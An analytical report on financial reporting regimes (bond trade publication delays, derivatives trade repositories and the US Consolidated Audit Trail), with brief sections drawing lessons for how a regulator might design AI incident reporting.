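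The DESK's *Simpler bond liquidity assessments diverge on either side of the Channel* explains that each state can still allow extra time before publication, but only for trades in its own government bonds. A government might use this power to attract dealers to its debt. Six months is a long delay in a bond market, but the old rules let some countries keep individual trades unpublished permanently. Bakopoulou and Scheicher add that the revised regulation's eventual goal is real-time publication, with delays expected to shrink.

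### The UK's size thresholds

The FCA replaced its quarterly calculations with bond features that anyone can look up, such as the issuer, issue size, currency, time to maturity and credit rating. These features determine how large a trade must be before the dealer may delay publication. The main government bond group covers issues of at least £2 billion from the UK, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the US, excluding inflation-linked bonds. The main corporate bond group covers issues of at least £500 million in sterling, euros or dollars.

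| Bond | Real time | One day | Two weeks | Three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government, up to 5 years | Up to £15m | Up to £50m | Up to £500m | Above £500m |
| Government, 5 to 15 years | Up to £10m | Up to £25m | Up to £250m | Above £250m |
| Government, over 15 years | Up to £5m | Up to £10m | Up to £100m | Above £100m |
| Corporate, investment-grade | Up to £1m | Up to £5m | Up to £25m | Above £25m |
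| Corporate, high-yield | Up to £1m | Up to £2.5m | Up to £10m | Above £10m |

In the UK, a €30 million trade in a German government bond with four years left to maturity would therefore stay unpublished for a day. The delay would be two weeks if the bond had 20 years left, and three months if it were a high-yield corporate bond.

"Real time" also allows some delay. Firms must report a trade as soon as possible and within 15 minutes, according to Bloomberg's *Bond Traders Find New Way to Get Early View of US Credit*. TRACE has the same limit.

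The FCA first proposed publishing the price of a medium-sized trade after 15 minutes and its size after three days. Many firms replied that this would give dealers no meaningful protection. Respondents' answers on when to publish the sizes of the largest trades ranged from the end of the day to never.

It decided to publish price and size together. It reasoned that, for the largest trades, publishing the price early would give investors little information but would reveal that a very large trade had taken place, which might make it more expensive for the dealer to resell the bonds. The maximum delay of three months is longer than the four weeks that applied to many trades under the old rules, but in exchange every trade is eventually published in full.

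### One feed for published trades

Prompt publication does not help investors who cannot find the trades, so both the EU and the UK planned a consolidated tape, a single feed that combines published trades from all trading venues and reporting services. The tape does not require firms to disclose anything new.

The UK bond tape, the first outside North America, started on 22 June 2026, according to the FCA's *Investors get real-time view of UK bond market activity* (2026). It covers 98% of the trading within its scope. ETS Connect UK runs it under a five-year contract, and the FCA supervises the quality, completeness and timeliness of the data. Ediphy, a competitor, challenged the contract award in court but dropped the case in May 2026.

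A group led by Ediphy won the contract for the EU's bond tape in July 2025. ESMA first aimed to launch the tape in the second quarter of 2026, but industry sources expected a delay until 2027, according to The DESK's *Market awaits CT news amid cross-Channel delays*. The TRADE's *Ediphy unveils £2,500-a-year service for aggregated UK, EU and US bond tape* reports that ESMA was still working on authorising the EU provider after the UK launch.

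### Early results

The FCA says the share of UK corporate bond trades reported in real time rose from under 5% to over 75% after the new rules began. For government bonds, it rose from around 30% to about 80%. The share reported in real time is much smaller when measured by value, because the few largest trades make up most of the money traded. *Will credit transparency beget credit liquidity?* (Barnes, 2026) cites an analysis by the trading platform Tradeweb, which found that the share of government bond volume published in real time rose from 3% to 16% in December 2025. Another 18% became visible within one trading day.

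These results are close to the forecast the FCA made in 2024 using three years of past trades. The FCA expected 75% of government bond trades, accounting for 13% of the total value of such trades, to be published in real time.

| FCA forecast: public within | Government trades | Government value | Corporate trades | Corporate value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real time | 75% | 13% | 84% | 28% |
| One trading day | 88% | 33% | 97% | 54% |
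| Two weeks | 99% | 94% | 99% | 75% |

Under this forecast, the remaining 1% of corporate bond trades, which can stay unpublished for three months, account for a quarter of the money traded. From the real-time data, an investor will learn almost everything about what a typical small trade costs, but may learn very little about how much of a bond has changed hands this week.

The number of real-time reports has so far risen less in the EU (122%) than in the UK (307%), according to figures from the data company Propellant Digital in The DESK's *UK bond transparency jump outpaces EU, with reporting up 307%* (2026). The EU figure covers only the first few days of its new rules. Growth rates can also mislead when the starting number is close to zero. Real-time reports of sterling corporate bond trades in the UK, for example, rose by 14,148%, mainly because the public had previously seen only a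 few dozen such trades over several months.

These figures don't measure whether trading has become cheaper or easier. Barnes wrote in June 2026 that nobody had reported a drop in liquidity since December, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't measure liquidity itself. Panellists at FIX EMEA Trading, an industry conference, said in March that it was too early to judge and that many traders were not yet using the new data. The FCA planned a formal review based on the first six months.

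Differences between UK and EU rules may also change where firms trade. The panellists discussed the risk that a firm could process a trade under whichever rules allow the longer delay. But when a UK firm trades with an EU firm, the trade becomes public after the shorter of the two delays. The panellists expected regulators to align the delays eventually.

### The dispute over large trades

Investors and fast electronic traders generally want quick publication, and they can point to the fall in US trading costs after TRACE began. FIA EPTA (2024) argued that prompt publication improves liquidity for trades of all sizes, including the largest, and that most delays should end on the same day. Some firms also told the FCA that its plan would publish most trades but too little of the total value traded. They feared that traders would combine orders into larger ones to qualify for a delay.

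The US experience is weaker evidence for publishing large trades, such as a €30 million block, in full, because TRACE hides the exact size of large trades at first. When US regulators decided in February 2024 to publish individual trades in the newest government bonds, they also capped the sizes shown.

Dealers also have some evidence on their side. *Rethinking Transparency* (Meli, Todorova and Diaz, 2024) studied European corporate bonds at a time when Brexit had changed how much information the public received about some trades. This allowed a comparison of more and less transparent trading that didn't rely only on differences between bonds. The paper distinguishes between dealers who buy a bond outright and dealers who act as agents, looking for another investor to take the other side. An agent carries little risk, but the seller has to wait and may not find a buyer.

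Meli and colleagues argue that publication pushes dealers to act as agents when holding bonds is expensive, and makes outright trades more expensive for bonds that are hard to match with a buyer. In one version of the study, costs fell for small trades but rose by 23% for larger trades in these hard-to-match bonds. That increase would add €6,900 to a block that previously cost €30,000 to trade.

All three researchers worked at Barclays, a large bond dealer with an interest in longer delays, so an independent study would be useful. Their result is still plausible, because the fall in costs for small trades agrees with the US research and the rise for large ones fits the pension fund example. Dealers' concerns are probably strongest for securities that rarely trade. ICMA (2025) reported "very strong concerns" about publishing prices after two days for structured finance products, which are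 securities backed by pools of loans or other assets. It said that only institutions trade them and that the market is highly illiquid.

The evidence supports some delay for large trades, especially in illiquid bonds, but does not show how long it should be. ESMA received 56 responses to its consultation, few with any numbers, so its *MiFIR review Final Report* (2024) assessed the effects mainly in words. The FCA also said it could not reasonably measure all the costs and benefits of its final changes. The regulator sensibly based the delays on how much each type of bond trades, but nobody has shown that three months works better than two weeks.

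Faster publication may also help some investors more than others. Bakopoulou and Scheicher note that euro-area government bonds are traded more than 50,000 times a day, or over twice a second when markets are busy. Firms with good software can use data on these trades immediately, while small investors may gain little from it. The consolidated tape makes the data easier to obtain, but investors still need staff and systems to analyse it.

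### Deferral for AI reports

An AI regulator could similarly demand a full report at once and let the company withhold certain details from the public for a while. The regulator could keep the description of an unfixed weakness private until the developer repairs it or a deadline passes, so that a slow repair could not keep it secret for years. It might never need to publish a customer's identity, but could still name the customer's industry. A trade secret, such as a training method, could stay private for a fixed period that the company would have to justify extending. Setting a separate delay for each detail would be better than holding back the whole report, because the public could learn promptly that an incident had happened and how serious it was. The 2018 bond rules show the risk of open-ended exceptions that differ between countries, since a company operating in several could look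 for the one that let it keep the most secret.

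## What supervisors learned from derivatives trade repositories

Derivatives reporting exists mainly for supervisors, whereas TRACE and the European bond rules are mainly about what the public can see. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US and the EU began requiring firms to report their derivatives to trade repositories, which are registered databases that supervisors can access. Firms usually have until the end of the next working day to report, which is slower than near-real-time reporting but faster than most deadlines in the AI incident laws. For most of the first decade, many of the reports contradicted each other or were out of date, and supervisors struggled to use them. The EU's data has improved a great deal since 2024, and supervisors now consult it regularly. In the best-known cases, however, the useful analysis came after the losses had occurred.

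### Why the G20 wanted every derivative reported

In 2008 the American insurer AIG nearly collapsed. It had sold banks large amounts of credit default swaps, which are derivatives that pay out if a borrower fails to repay. As the insured debts lost value, the banks demanded collateral that AIG could not raise, and the US government rescued it. AIG had made these contracts privately, so officials had no central record of who would lose money if it failed.

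The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most US derivatives, says the leaders of the G20 group of large economies agreed on four reforms. Firms would report trades to repositories, trade standard contracts on exchanges or electronic platforms, pass those contracts through a clearing house, and hold more capital and collateral against other contracts. A clearing house steps between the two parties to a trade and pays one if the other defaults.

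The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires reports on all swaps, a large family of derivatives in which two parties exchange payments, so that regulators can find positions big enough to destabilise the market. Normally only one party reports, usually the dealer. The CFTC receives the reports on most swaps. The SEC is responsible for swaps on individual shares, and its reporting rules took effect only in November 2021. Congress also wanted the public to see swap prices soon after each trade, as it can see bond prices through TRACE.

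In the EU, reporting under the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR) began in 2014. The rules cover derivatives traded on exchanges as well as privately, and they generally require both parties to report. This doubles much of the work, but it lets supervisors compare two accounts of the same trade.

### Reporting one swap

Suppose a Dutch insurer and a French bank agree an interest rate swap on a Monday afternoon. For ten years the bank will pay the insurer a fixed 3% a year on €50 million, and the insurer will pay the bank whatever the market interest rate turns out to be. The €50 million never changes hands. It is the swap's notional amount, which the firms use only to calculate the payments. Under EMIR, the report then goes through these steps:

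1. Each firm fills in a report with three kinds of identifier. A legal entity identifier (LEI), a code of 20 characters, stands for each firm. A unique product identifier, or a security code called an ISIN if the contract has one, describes the type of swap. A unique transaction identifier belongs to this trade alone, and both firms must use the same one.
2. Both firms send their reports to a repository by the end of Tuesday. The insurer may pay the bank or another company to file for it, but remains legally responsible.
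3. The repository checks each report against ESMA's validation rules and rejects it if, for example, a compulsory field is empty.
4. The repository looks for two reports that name the same two firms and the same trade, which is called pairing. If the firms use different repositories, the repositories compare their records. They then check whether the other details agree, which is called matching.
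5. Every day the repository sends supervisors one file with all the new reports and another with the current state of every open contract.
6. Until the swap ends, the firms report any changes to it and update its value daily.

A supervisor might therefore not see Monday's swap until Wednesday. Each supervisor's legal mandate determines which trades it can see. ESMA and the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, have access to all the data. The EU's energy regulator sees only derivatives based on energy and emission allowances, and a national supervisor sees the trades of the firms and markets it oversees.

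In 2025 about 184,000 firms reported 13.8 billion events, and an average of 35.6 million contracts were open at any time, according to ESMA's *2025 Report on Quality and Use of Data* (2026).

### How often the two reports agree

The first official matching rate became public only after journalists made a freedom of information request. According to FX Markets' *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%*, repositories had properly matched just 40% of swap trades, though some in the market had feared a lower rate.

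ESMA later published regular figures for pairing. This is the easier of the two tests because the reports need to agree on only three fields, which identify the two firms and the trade. According to ESMA's *EMIR and SFTR data quality report*, the pairing rate rose from about 40% to 53% during 2020, leaving around 20 million open derivatives unpaired. The rate reached about 60% by the end of 2021, which ESMA's *EMIR and SFTR data quality report 2021* (2022) called unsatisfactory.

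| Date | Share of reports that had a partner |
|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 40% |
| End of 2020 | 53% |
| End of 2021 | About 60% |
| Mid-2024, soon after new rules began | About 70% |
| End of 2025 | 88% to 90% |

The last two figures come from ESMA's data on the share of reports that were unpaired, which fell from around 30% to 10–12%. They are only roughly comparable with the earlier figures because the reporting rules changed in between. Brexit also removed about half of all reported derivatives at the end of 2020, when British firms stopped reporting to the EU.

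Paired reports can still disagree on the details. In 2021, under a similar EU scheme for loans of securities, about 60% of reports had a partner, but the terms of the loan agreed in only about 40% of cases and the collateral in about 30%. Matching reports can also both be wrong. If the bank in the example also files for the insurer, it can copy its own mistake into both reports.

### The commonest errors

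Many pairs of reports fail to match because the two firms never agreed on a trade identifier, or because one entered the wrong code for the other. Others fail because the firms count differently. One firm may report 1,000 separate trades while the other reports a single combined position, which leaves 999 reports unmatched even if both firms reported honestly. This happens most with contracts that go through clearing houses.

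Some firms do not report at all. In 2020 ESMA estimated that between 3.2 and 3.7 million open derivatives were missing a report from one of the two parties, or 8% to 9% of those it could check. It could detect these gaps only because the other party had reported. When British firms left the scheme, ESMA detected far fewer missing reports, partly because many EU firms' trades no longer had a second report to compare.

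Outdated valuations were a bigger problem than late reports. In 2021, firms filed fewer than 10% of new reports late, but about 20% of the open derivatives that needed daily valuations had not received one for more than 15 days, and some had not received one for years. A year earlier, ESMA had found hundreds of thousands of contracts with valuations dating from 2015 to 2018. Some of these contracts had probably ended without anybody reporting it. In the data for December 2019, 748 contracts had valuation dates in the future.

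A few wildly wrong values can make a total useless. ESMA repeatedly found single contracts with a reported value above €100 billion. Some large contracts are real, so automatic checks cannot reject every unusual value, and somebody has to ask the firm. Between August 2020 and August 2021, ESMA sent national supervisors 84 notifications covering 3,493 suspicious values and received 19 replies that explained the value or promised to contact the firm.

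The repositories made mistakes too. In a test with four national supervisors, ESMA compared the files the supervisors had received with the files they should have received. On average, the files lacked 1.7% of the correct records and contained 4.5% too many. In the worst case, one repository left out 10.7% of the records that one supervisor should have received. ESMA has since taken action against repositories with poor systems for giving authorities access (ESMA, 2024).

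### The new rules of 2022 to 2024

The CFTC rewrote its reporting rules in two steps, which took effect in December 2022 and January 2024. It specified the fields that firms must fill in, required repositories to check them, and introduced the same product and transaction identifiers that the EU uses. These changes addressed the lack of a common format, which had made the early data hard to use. But their effect on accuracy is hard to measure from outside, because each swap has only one report and there is no second report to match it against.

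The EU's new derivatives reporting rules began in April 2024. Firms and repositories now send every report in one standard computer format, and products without an ISIN must have the new product identifier. Repositories rejected about 20% of reports at first, but only 1% to 2.5% by February 2025, according to ESMA's *2024 Report on Quality and Use of Data* (2025). Firms also had to update their reports on about 12 million older derivatives, 36% of those open when the rules began, and had finished all but 2% of them by February 2025.

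Most other measures improved over the next year and a half. The share of contracts with an outdated valuation fell from 25% to under 5%, and the share with a blank or implausible end date fell from 11% to 2%. But the share with no valuation rose to 13% at the end of 2024 and above 25% in the second quarter of 2025, before falling to about 10%. A supervisor using the data in spring 2025 to estimate banks' losses would have had no current value for more than a quarter of contracts.

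Along with the new formats, direct contact with firms probably contributed to the improvement. ESMA and 18 national supervisors contacted 86 reporting firms about 228 specific problems. A year later, the number of misreported derivatives had fallen by at least half in 149 of these cases, or 65%. In an earlier exercise, ESMA picked out ten firms with many late reports. After supervisors spoke to them, four filed no more late reports and the other six filed fewer. Because a small number of large firms cause much of the trouble, supervisors can make real progress by contacting only a few firms.

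Supervisors have rarely used fines. In 2024 EU authorities took two formal measures for EMIR reporting failures and imposed a total of €90,000 in fines, down from seven measures and €342,705 in 2023. These sums are trivial for a large bank. The recent gains suggest that heavy fines may not be necessary, although a firm that ignores its supervisor faces little penalty.

Firms now want relief from the cost of reporting the same trades under several laws. In July 2026 ESMA (2026) proposed that they report each transaction once for all purposes, and estimated savings of up to €1 billion a year. Linklaters' *ESMA’s final report proposes annual net cost savings* says the change could be in place by the second half of 2031. The industry would also like only one party to report each trade. ESMA prefers to let one party report on behalf of the other, but the industry may still get its way, according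 to Wilkes's *Lifeline keeps Europe’s hopes afloat for single-sided reporting* (2026). A single report would be cheaper, but supervisors could no longer compare the two parties' reports, which is how most of the reporting errors were found. It would be safer to wait until the rate at which those reports match has stayed high for several years.

### The London Whale

In early 2012 traders at JPMorgan's investment office in London built up a position in credit default swaps that exceeded $150 billion, according to remarks on the CFTC's website. Competitors nicknamed the trader behind it the London Whale, and the bank eventually lost more than $6 billion. The CFTC did not yet receive swap reports, so it could see only the part of the position that had gone through a clearing house.

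Reporting of interest rate and credit index swaps began around the start of 2013. On 19 March that year, Scott O'Malia, a CFTC commissioner, said the data was "not usable in its current form" and that staff "currently cannot find the 'London Whale' in the current data files", according to Compliance Week's *Big data is the commission's biggest problem*. The traders had built that position a year earlier, before reporting began, so the new system could not have caught the trade as it happened. O'Malia's point was that staff could not find even a famous position they already knew about.

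O'Malia said the CFTC, in its hurry to write the rules, had not told firms what format to use. He also blamed the agency's lack of the necessary technology. "None of our computer programs load this data without crashing", he said, as quoted in The OTC Space's *CFTC drowning in new data, O’Malia says* (2013). The agency was then receiving data on only thousands of swaps a day, compared with the 53 million records that EU repositories now take in.

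By January 2014 the CFTC could calculate market totals. O'Malia (2014), in *Swap and Trade Repositories*, presented weekly figures showing about $343 trillion in notional amounts of interest rate swaps at the start of that month, of which 58% had gone through a clearing house. But totals do not show which firms are at risk, and more than a year after reporting began, O'Malia said that the CFTC still could not use the data to identify and measure risk exposures, according to WatersTechnology's *CFTC Unable to Perform "Basic" Analysis of Swap Data*.

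The CFTC eventually settled with JPMorgan in October 2013 over the bank's use of what the law calls a "manipulative device". O'Malia (2013) dissented in *Statement of Commissioner Scott D. O'Malia Regarding JPMorgan's Use of Manipulative Device* because he wanted the agency to investigate the more serious charge of price manipulation. The investigation followed a public scandal, and the new reporting system played no part in discovering the trades.

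### Archegos

The data was much better by March 2021, when Archegos Capital Management failed and cost its banks more than $10 billion. Archegos was a family office, a firm that manages one family's money, and US law exempted it from the reports that hedge funds must file. It had bet heavily on a few companies through total return swaps. In these swaps, the bank pays the client if a share price rises, and the client pays the bank if it falls. The bank usually buys the shares to protect itself, and the client puts down only a fraction of their value.

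Suppose a client with $100 million makes the same $100 million bet on one company with each of six banks, and gives each bank a $15 million deposit. The client has $10 million left. Each bank sees a moderate position and may assume the client has $85 million in reserve. If the share price falls by 20%, the client owes $120 million in total, $20 million more than it ever had. The banks then sell the shares they hold at the same time, and the price falls further. Archegos's bets were also about six times its capital.

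No single bank could see Archegos's whole position, but anyone with access to all the trade reports could search for its identifier and add up the results. ESMA's *Leverage and derivatives* (2022) did this after the collapse and found trades with eight EU firms in six banking groups. Between mid-January and mid-March 2021, the notional amount of Archegos's swaps with firms in the European Economic Area rose by about 365%. On 26 February, five companies made up 80% of its bets on rising prices. Its bet on one of them grew tenfold between August and late January, then roughly fourfold more by 17 March. The value of its swaps collapsed from 24 March, and Archegos defaulted on 26 March.

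The reports therefore contained warning signs about two months before the default, so the delay of one working day in filing made little difference. ESMA's May 2022 article records no supervisor acting on these signs in time, and it does not record when anyone first looked. ESMA concluded that regulators can use the data to track this kind of risk. That is true, but it was easier to show in hindsight because ESMA's analysts already knew the client's name. To find the client in February 2021, a supervisor would have needed a program that searched tens of millions of open contracts for any client whose bets were growing quickly and concentrated in a few shares.

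That supervisor would also have seen only some of Archegos's positions. Most of the trades in the 2020 data were with British banks, whose reports disappeared from the EU system after Brexit. US rules did not yet require reports on swaps of this kind. One week before the default, the EU data contained a position worth just over 3% of one company's freely traded shares, which is large but perhaps not alarming. The SEC later alleged that Archegos's total holdings, including swaps, exceeded half the shares of five companies.

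European supervisors had no direct power over Archegos, but they could have asked the banks they supervised why Archegos's deposits were so small. At Credit Suisse, which lost $5.5 billion, the average deposit on Archegos's swaps had fallen from 20% to 7.5% in 2019. The main response came after the losses. US reporting of these swaps began in November 2021, and the SEC proposed requiring investors to disclose very large swap positions publicly and large hedge fund advisers to report extraordinary losses within one business day.

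### The UK pension fund crisis

In September 2022 the danger came from liability-driven investment (LDI), a strategy that supervisors already knew about. Many British pension funds used it to protect themselves against falling interest rates. LDI funds bought UK government bonds, often with borrowed money, and held interest rate swaps. After the government announced large unfunded tax cuts on 23 September, interest rates on long-term bonds jumped and the funds faced urgent demands for collateral. They sold bonds to raise cash, which pushed interest rates higher and led to more demands.

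The Bank of England learned from fund managers how close some of their funds were to failing. It stopped the spiral by buying about £19 billion of long-term government bonds between 28 September and the middle of October.

Derivatives reports covered only part of this danger. They showed who held which swaps, but not how much spare cash each fund had. Much of the borrowing fell under separate reporting rules. The data was also split, because British firms now reported to UK repositories, while many of the LDI funds were based in Ireland and Luxembourg and reported in the EU.

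ESMA staff later tested how well the EU-based funds could withstand another shock. They combined the swap reports with reports on secured borrowing and on the funds themselves, then recalculated the value of every swap at higher interest rates to estimate how much collateral each fund would have to provide. For example, if a fund receives a fixed 3.5% for 20 years on £100 million and market rates rise to 4.5%, the swap loses about £13 million, and the fund must hand over that much collateral. Comparing the fund's total swap losses with its reserves shows whether it would survive.

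Supervisors needed this kind of calculation before the crisis of September 2022. ESMA published part of the work in 2025. Irish and Luxembourg regulators had already acted in 2024, requiring sterling LDI funds to hold enough in reserve to withstand a rise of three percentage points in bond yields.

### What regular use requires

Supervisors have had more success when they knew which market to watch. ESMA reports that national authorities checked EMIR data almost every day during the energy crisis of 2022 and 2023 to follow derivatives markets and help governments decide how to respond. When several US regional banks ran into trouble in 2023 and the cost of insuring European banks' debt became volatile, authorities used the data to look for firms in their own countries that might lose money. These examples come from the supervisors themselves, and ESMA does not identify a failure that this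 monitoring prevented. Still, ruling out large losses is useful in a crisis.

Central banks and regulators also use the reports for slower work. Researchers at the European Central Bank (ECB) have studied how banks protect themselves against interest rate changes, how investors borrow to profit from small price gaps between government bonds and related derivatives, and how problems in commodity derivatives could spread. ESMA used the data to decide which derivatives trade often enough for prompt publication and to simulate how many firms new clearing rules would affect. None of this work needs next-day reports, and accurate data that arrived a month later would serve most of it equally well.

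Using the data takes a lot of preparation. Analysts must remove duplicates and impossible values, work out which reports describe the same trade, and often join several datasets. When ESMA tested whether repositories had updated their files correctly in 2021, it processed more than 300 million activity records and 80 million records of open contracts for each week it examined. EU supervisors now have a network of more than 300 data experts who share the code for over 20 tools, though they also work on other financial data. The ECB still says that poor data seriously limits what it can do with EMIR reports.

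Reporting speed was therefore rarely the main constraint. The US could not measure risk until it had usable formats and working software, and the EU took more than a decade to get close to 90% of reports paired. Oversight of Archegos lacked an automatic search for dangerous positions, access to other countries' data, and a supervisor ready to question the banks, and a one-hour reporting deadline would not have provided any of these.

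An AI regulator would start with less than derivatives supervisors had. Both parties to a swap can report it, but usually only one company knows what its model did in an AI incident. A victim could file a second report, but Hugging Face did not know in July whose agents had attacked it, and Philadelphia police did not know that a model had written a tip they received. Models, agents and incidents also have no shared identifiers. If a developer, a cloud provider and a victim each reported the same event, the regulator might count three incidents, or fail to notice that three small reports described one large one. Governments could help prevent this by introducing common identifiers before the first reports arrive. Without a second report, the regulator would still need other ways to check a company's account, such as preserved logs and inspections.

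## What a full record of US share trading costs

Derivatives reports cover contracts that firms have already signed. For shares, US regulators also wanted to see every order, including the many that never lead to a trade. The result was the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), probably the closest thing in finance to a complete log of what people do in a market. It took almost 14 years to finish, and its yearly budget is still more than double the original forecast. Regulators have also dropped most of the customer details it was meant to hold. Even CAT is not real-time, because firms report the next morning.

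### The flash crash and the scattered records

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell hundreds of points in a few minutes and regained most of them almost as quickly. At its lowest, it was down about 9% on the day. The SEC and the CFTC published their full account of this "flash crash" on 30 September, nearly five months later.

Part of the difficulty was that no single record covered the whole market. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the separate records investigators used instead. They could ask brokers for "electronic blue sheets", but these listed only completed trades. FINRA's predecessor had set up an audit trail for Nasdaq shares after a 1996 settlement with the SEC, and a group of exchanges trading options (rights to buy or sell a share at a fixed price) had set up another after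 a settlement in 2000. Exchanges also kept their own records. Staff had to convert all of this into one format and then work out which records belonged to the same order, sometimes without a shared identifier to link two datasets.

According to SIFMA's *Government in the Dark*, the SEC ordered the new system in response to the crash. The SEC published its proposal on 26 May 2010, 20 days after the crash, so it had probably already been working on the idea.

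### What the audit trail records

Suppose an investor tells a broker to buy 1,000 shares at $20 or less. The broker sends the order to an exchange, which finds a seller for 400 shares, and the investor then cancels the rest. The audit trail receives a report of each step:

1. The broker reports receiving the order.
2. The broker reports sending it to the exchange.
3. The exchange reports receiving it.
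4. The exchange reports the trade in 400 shares.
5. The broker and the exchange report the cancellation of the other 600.

The firms attach their own order numbers to these reports. FINRA CAT, the FINRA subsidiary that runs the system, links the numbers and gives the whole order a single identifier. Both sides report the handover, as with derivatives in the EU. Some trading firms consider this double reporting wasteful and want to stop reporting orders that the exchange reports anyway.

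Investigators need records of cancelled orders to detect spoofing, in which traders place orders that they intend to cancel. A trader who wants to buy cheaply might place several large orders to sell, wait for the price to fall, buy at the lower price and then cancel the sell orders. The blue sheets would show an ordinary purchase, while the audit trail would also show the cancelled sell orders that moved the price.

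Only regulators can use the data. These include the SEC, FINRA and the exchanges, which police their own markets. None of them may use the combined record for commercial purposes.

The record still has gaps. Until July 2030, firms do not have to report certain orders and quotes that people call out on exchange floors. SIFMA (2026) warns of a larger gap if the SEC lets investors trade shares as digital tokens without going through an exchange or broker, because nobody would have to report those trades.

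### Hundreds of billions of events a day

The 2016 plan for the audit trail forecast about 58 billion records a day. In 2024 the audit trail took in 154 trillion events, or about 611 billion per trading day, more than ten times the forecast. Options quotes account for much of the growth. The number of quotes on the public feed for US options rose from about 8.8 billion on a typical day in January 2017 to 243.8 billion by March 2025, mostly because computers constantly adjust their offers as share prices move.

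The SEC's 2010 proposal asked for most of this information in real time. Firms replied that real-time reporting would be very expensive and would produce more errors. The final rule, in 2012, gave them until the next morning to report, and a correct record took longer than that. The SEC had concluded that most of the benefits did not depend on instant reports. That was reasonable for a system used mainly for investigation, since staff spend months reconstructing a crash or building a manipulation case.

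| Deadline (Eastern Time) | What happens |
|---|---|
| 8 a.m., first day after the trade | Brokers and exchanges report |
| Noon, first day | FINRA CAT tells them about errors |
| 8 a.m., second day | Regulators can see the raw data |
| 8 a.m., third day | Firms send corrections |
| 8 a.m., sixth day | Regulators can see corrected and linked data |

The 2016 plan set an initial maximum error rate of 5%. FINRA would not close its older audit trail until brokers' error rates had stayed at or below 5% before corrections and 2% after them for at least 180 days, and it closed that system in September 2021. If even 1% of all events in 2024 had contained a mistake, regulators would have received about six billion faulty records a day.

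Correcting errors also costs money, because each late or revised record can force the computers to rebuild the chain it belongs to. In 2025 the exchanges suggested telling brokers about linking errors only twice, on the second and third mornings. Brokers could have sent later corrections but would not have learned whether these had worked. Industry groups feared that the data would become less accurate, and the exchanges did not formally propose the change. The SEC has asked whether a common format would help, since FINRA CAT still has to convert several formats. It has also asked whether firms could report less often than daily to save money.

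### Fourteen years to build

The SEC approved the exchanges' plan in November 2016. Exchanges were to start reporting within a year, large brokers within two and small brokers within three, so the system should have covered everyone by November 2019.

In January 2017 the exchanges chose Thesys Technologies, a small trading-technology company, to build the record. The exchanges missed the first deadline and began reporting a year late, in November 2018. Early in 2019, after further delays, they dropped Thesys and gave the job to FINRA. Brokers started reporting in mid-2020.

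In May 2020 the SEC responded to the delays by setting milestones and making the exchanges liable for a large part of the costs if they missed them. The exchanges declared the system complete in July 2024. SIFMA, whose members pay most of the bill, argues that the rush after 2020 left too little control over total spending. The penalties therefore seem to have ended the delays but increased spending.

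| Estimate or budget | Yearly cost of running the system |
|---|---|
| SEC estimate, 2016 | $55.8 million |
| First budget for 2025 | $248 million |
| Budget for 2025 as revised in November 2025 | $188 million |
| First budget for 2026 | $156 million |
| Budget for 2026 as of March 2026 | $147 million |

SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in September 2025 that the costs had "ballooned beyond belief" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Most of the overrun came from the number of records, which the planners badly underestimated. They overestimated the cost of handling each one. The 2016 estimate works out at about $3.80 per million records, while even the highest budget, divided by the number of events in 2024, comes to about $1.60 per million.

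The later savings came partly from keeping less data. A March 2026 amendment lets the exchanges delete all data after three years, options market makers' quotes after six months, and interim versions of each day's record after 15 days. A spending cap now limits the extra costs of SEC requests.

The budget also leaves out what firms spend preparing their reports, which is probably much more. In 2016 the SEC estimated the total yearly cost to exchanges and brokers at about $1.7 billion. In April 2026 it asked for current figures.

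### Who decides and who pays

The exchanges and FINRA jointly own the audit trail. Each has one vote on the committee that runs it, so a company that owns several exchanges has several votes. By FINRA's count in October 2025, four such companies held 21 of the 27 votes. FINRA had one, although it pays more than any exchange and does most of the monitoring across markets. Brokers have no vote. The SEC decides what firms must report and has used the data heavily, but it pays nothing.

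The exchanges and FINRA currently pay a third of the cost, and the buyers' brokers and the sellers' brokers pay a third each. SIFMA puts the brokers' real share at 80% or more because they also fund FINRA. SIFMA represents brokers, so it has reason to stress their burden, but it is right in its basic complaint that those who pay cannot refuse requests for more data from people who do not pay for it.

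In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down an earlier version of this arrangement, which the SEC had approved in 2023. According to SIFMA, the court found it unlawful to let the exchanges pass their own share of the cost on to brokers. The exchanges then funded the system from a reserve they had already collected.

The SEC approved the current arrangement in March 2026. It bars the exchanges from creating a new fee to pass on their share directly, but they can still seek to recover the money through other charges. SIFMA says brokers could still end up paying everything. The American Securities Association, which also fought the one-minute bond rule, has gone back to the same court. The exchanges may not bill brokers under this arrangement after 31 March 2028.

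### What regulators have done with the data

The SEC says it needs the audit trail to follow orders across markets, investigate manipulation and reconstruct unusual events. Supporters made a similar case in a form letter, which the SEC lists as *Letter Type D*, and expressed "strong support of preserving and improving the CAT".

In December 2022 the SEC charged an employee of a large asset manager with tipping off an associate about the company's coming trades, in a scheme that allegedly made at least $47 million. SEC staff used the audit trail to find the pattern, which would have been hard to see in the records of one broker or exchange.

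They also used it to study GameStop, a video game retailer whose share price soared in January 2021 as small investors rushed to buy. A popular explanation was that short sellers, who had bet on a fall, had to buy shares to close their bets. By looking at individual accounts, the staff found that these purchases made up only a small part of the buying. Public price data could not have shown this. However, the staff published their report in October 2021, almost nine months after the event, which was longer than they took to explain the flash crash. The report also covered wider questions about market rules, and the audit trail was still incomplete, but writing up the analysis clearly took far longer than collecting the data.

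The SEC has also used the records to write rules, including four major proposals on share trading in late 2022 and early 2023. SIFMA objects that nothing limits this use, whereas the exchanges may use the data only for regulation. Good data makes for better rules, but outsiders can't see the records they would need to check the SEC's calculations.

### Customer details and surveillance

The original plan would have put customers' names, addresses, dates of birth, account numbers and social security numbers into the system. Securities firms said for years that this would attract hackers, and SIFMA (2025) called it "a ripe target for cyber criminals". The SEC removed the details in three steps:

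- In March 2020 it dropped social security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers.
- In February 2025 it dropped the names, addresses and birth years of US individuals.
- In January 2026 it made these changes permanent, extended them to foreigners and companies, and allowed the exchanges to delete customer details they had already collected.

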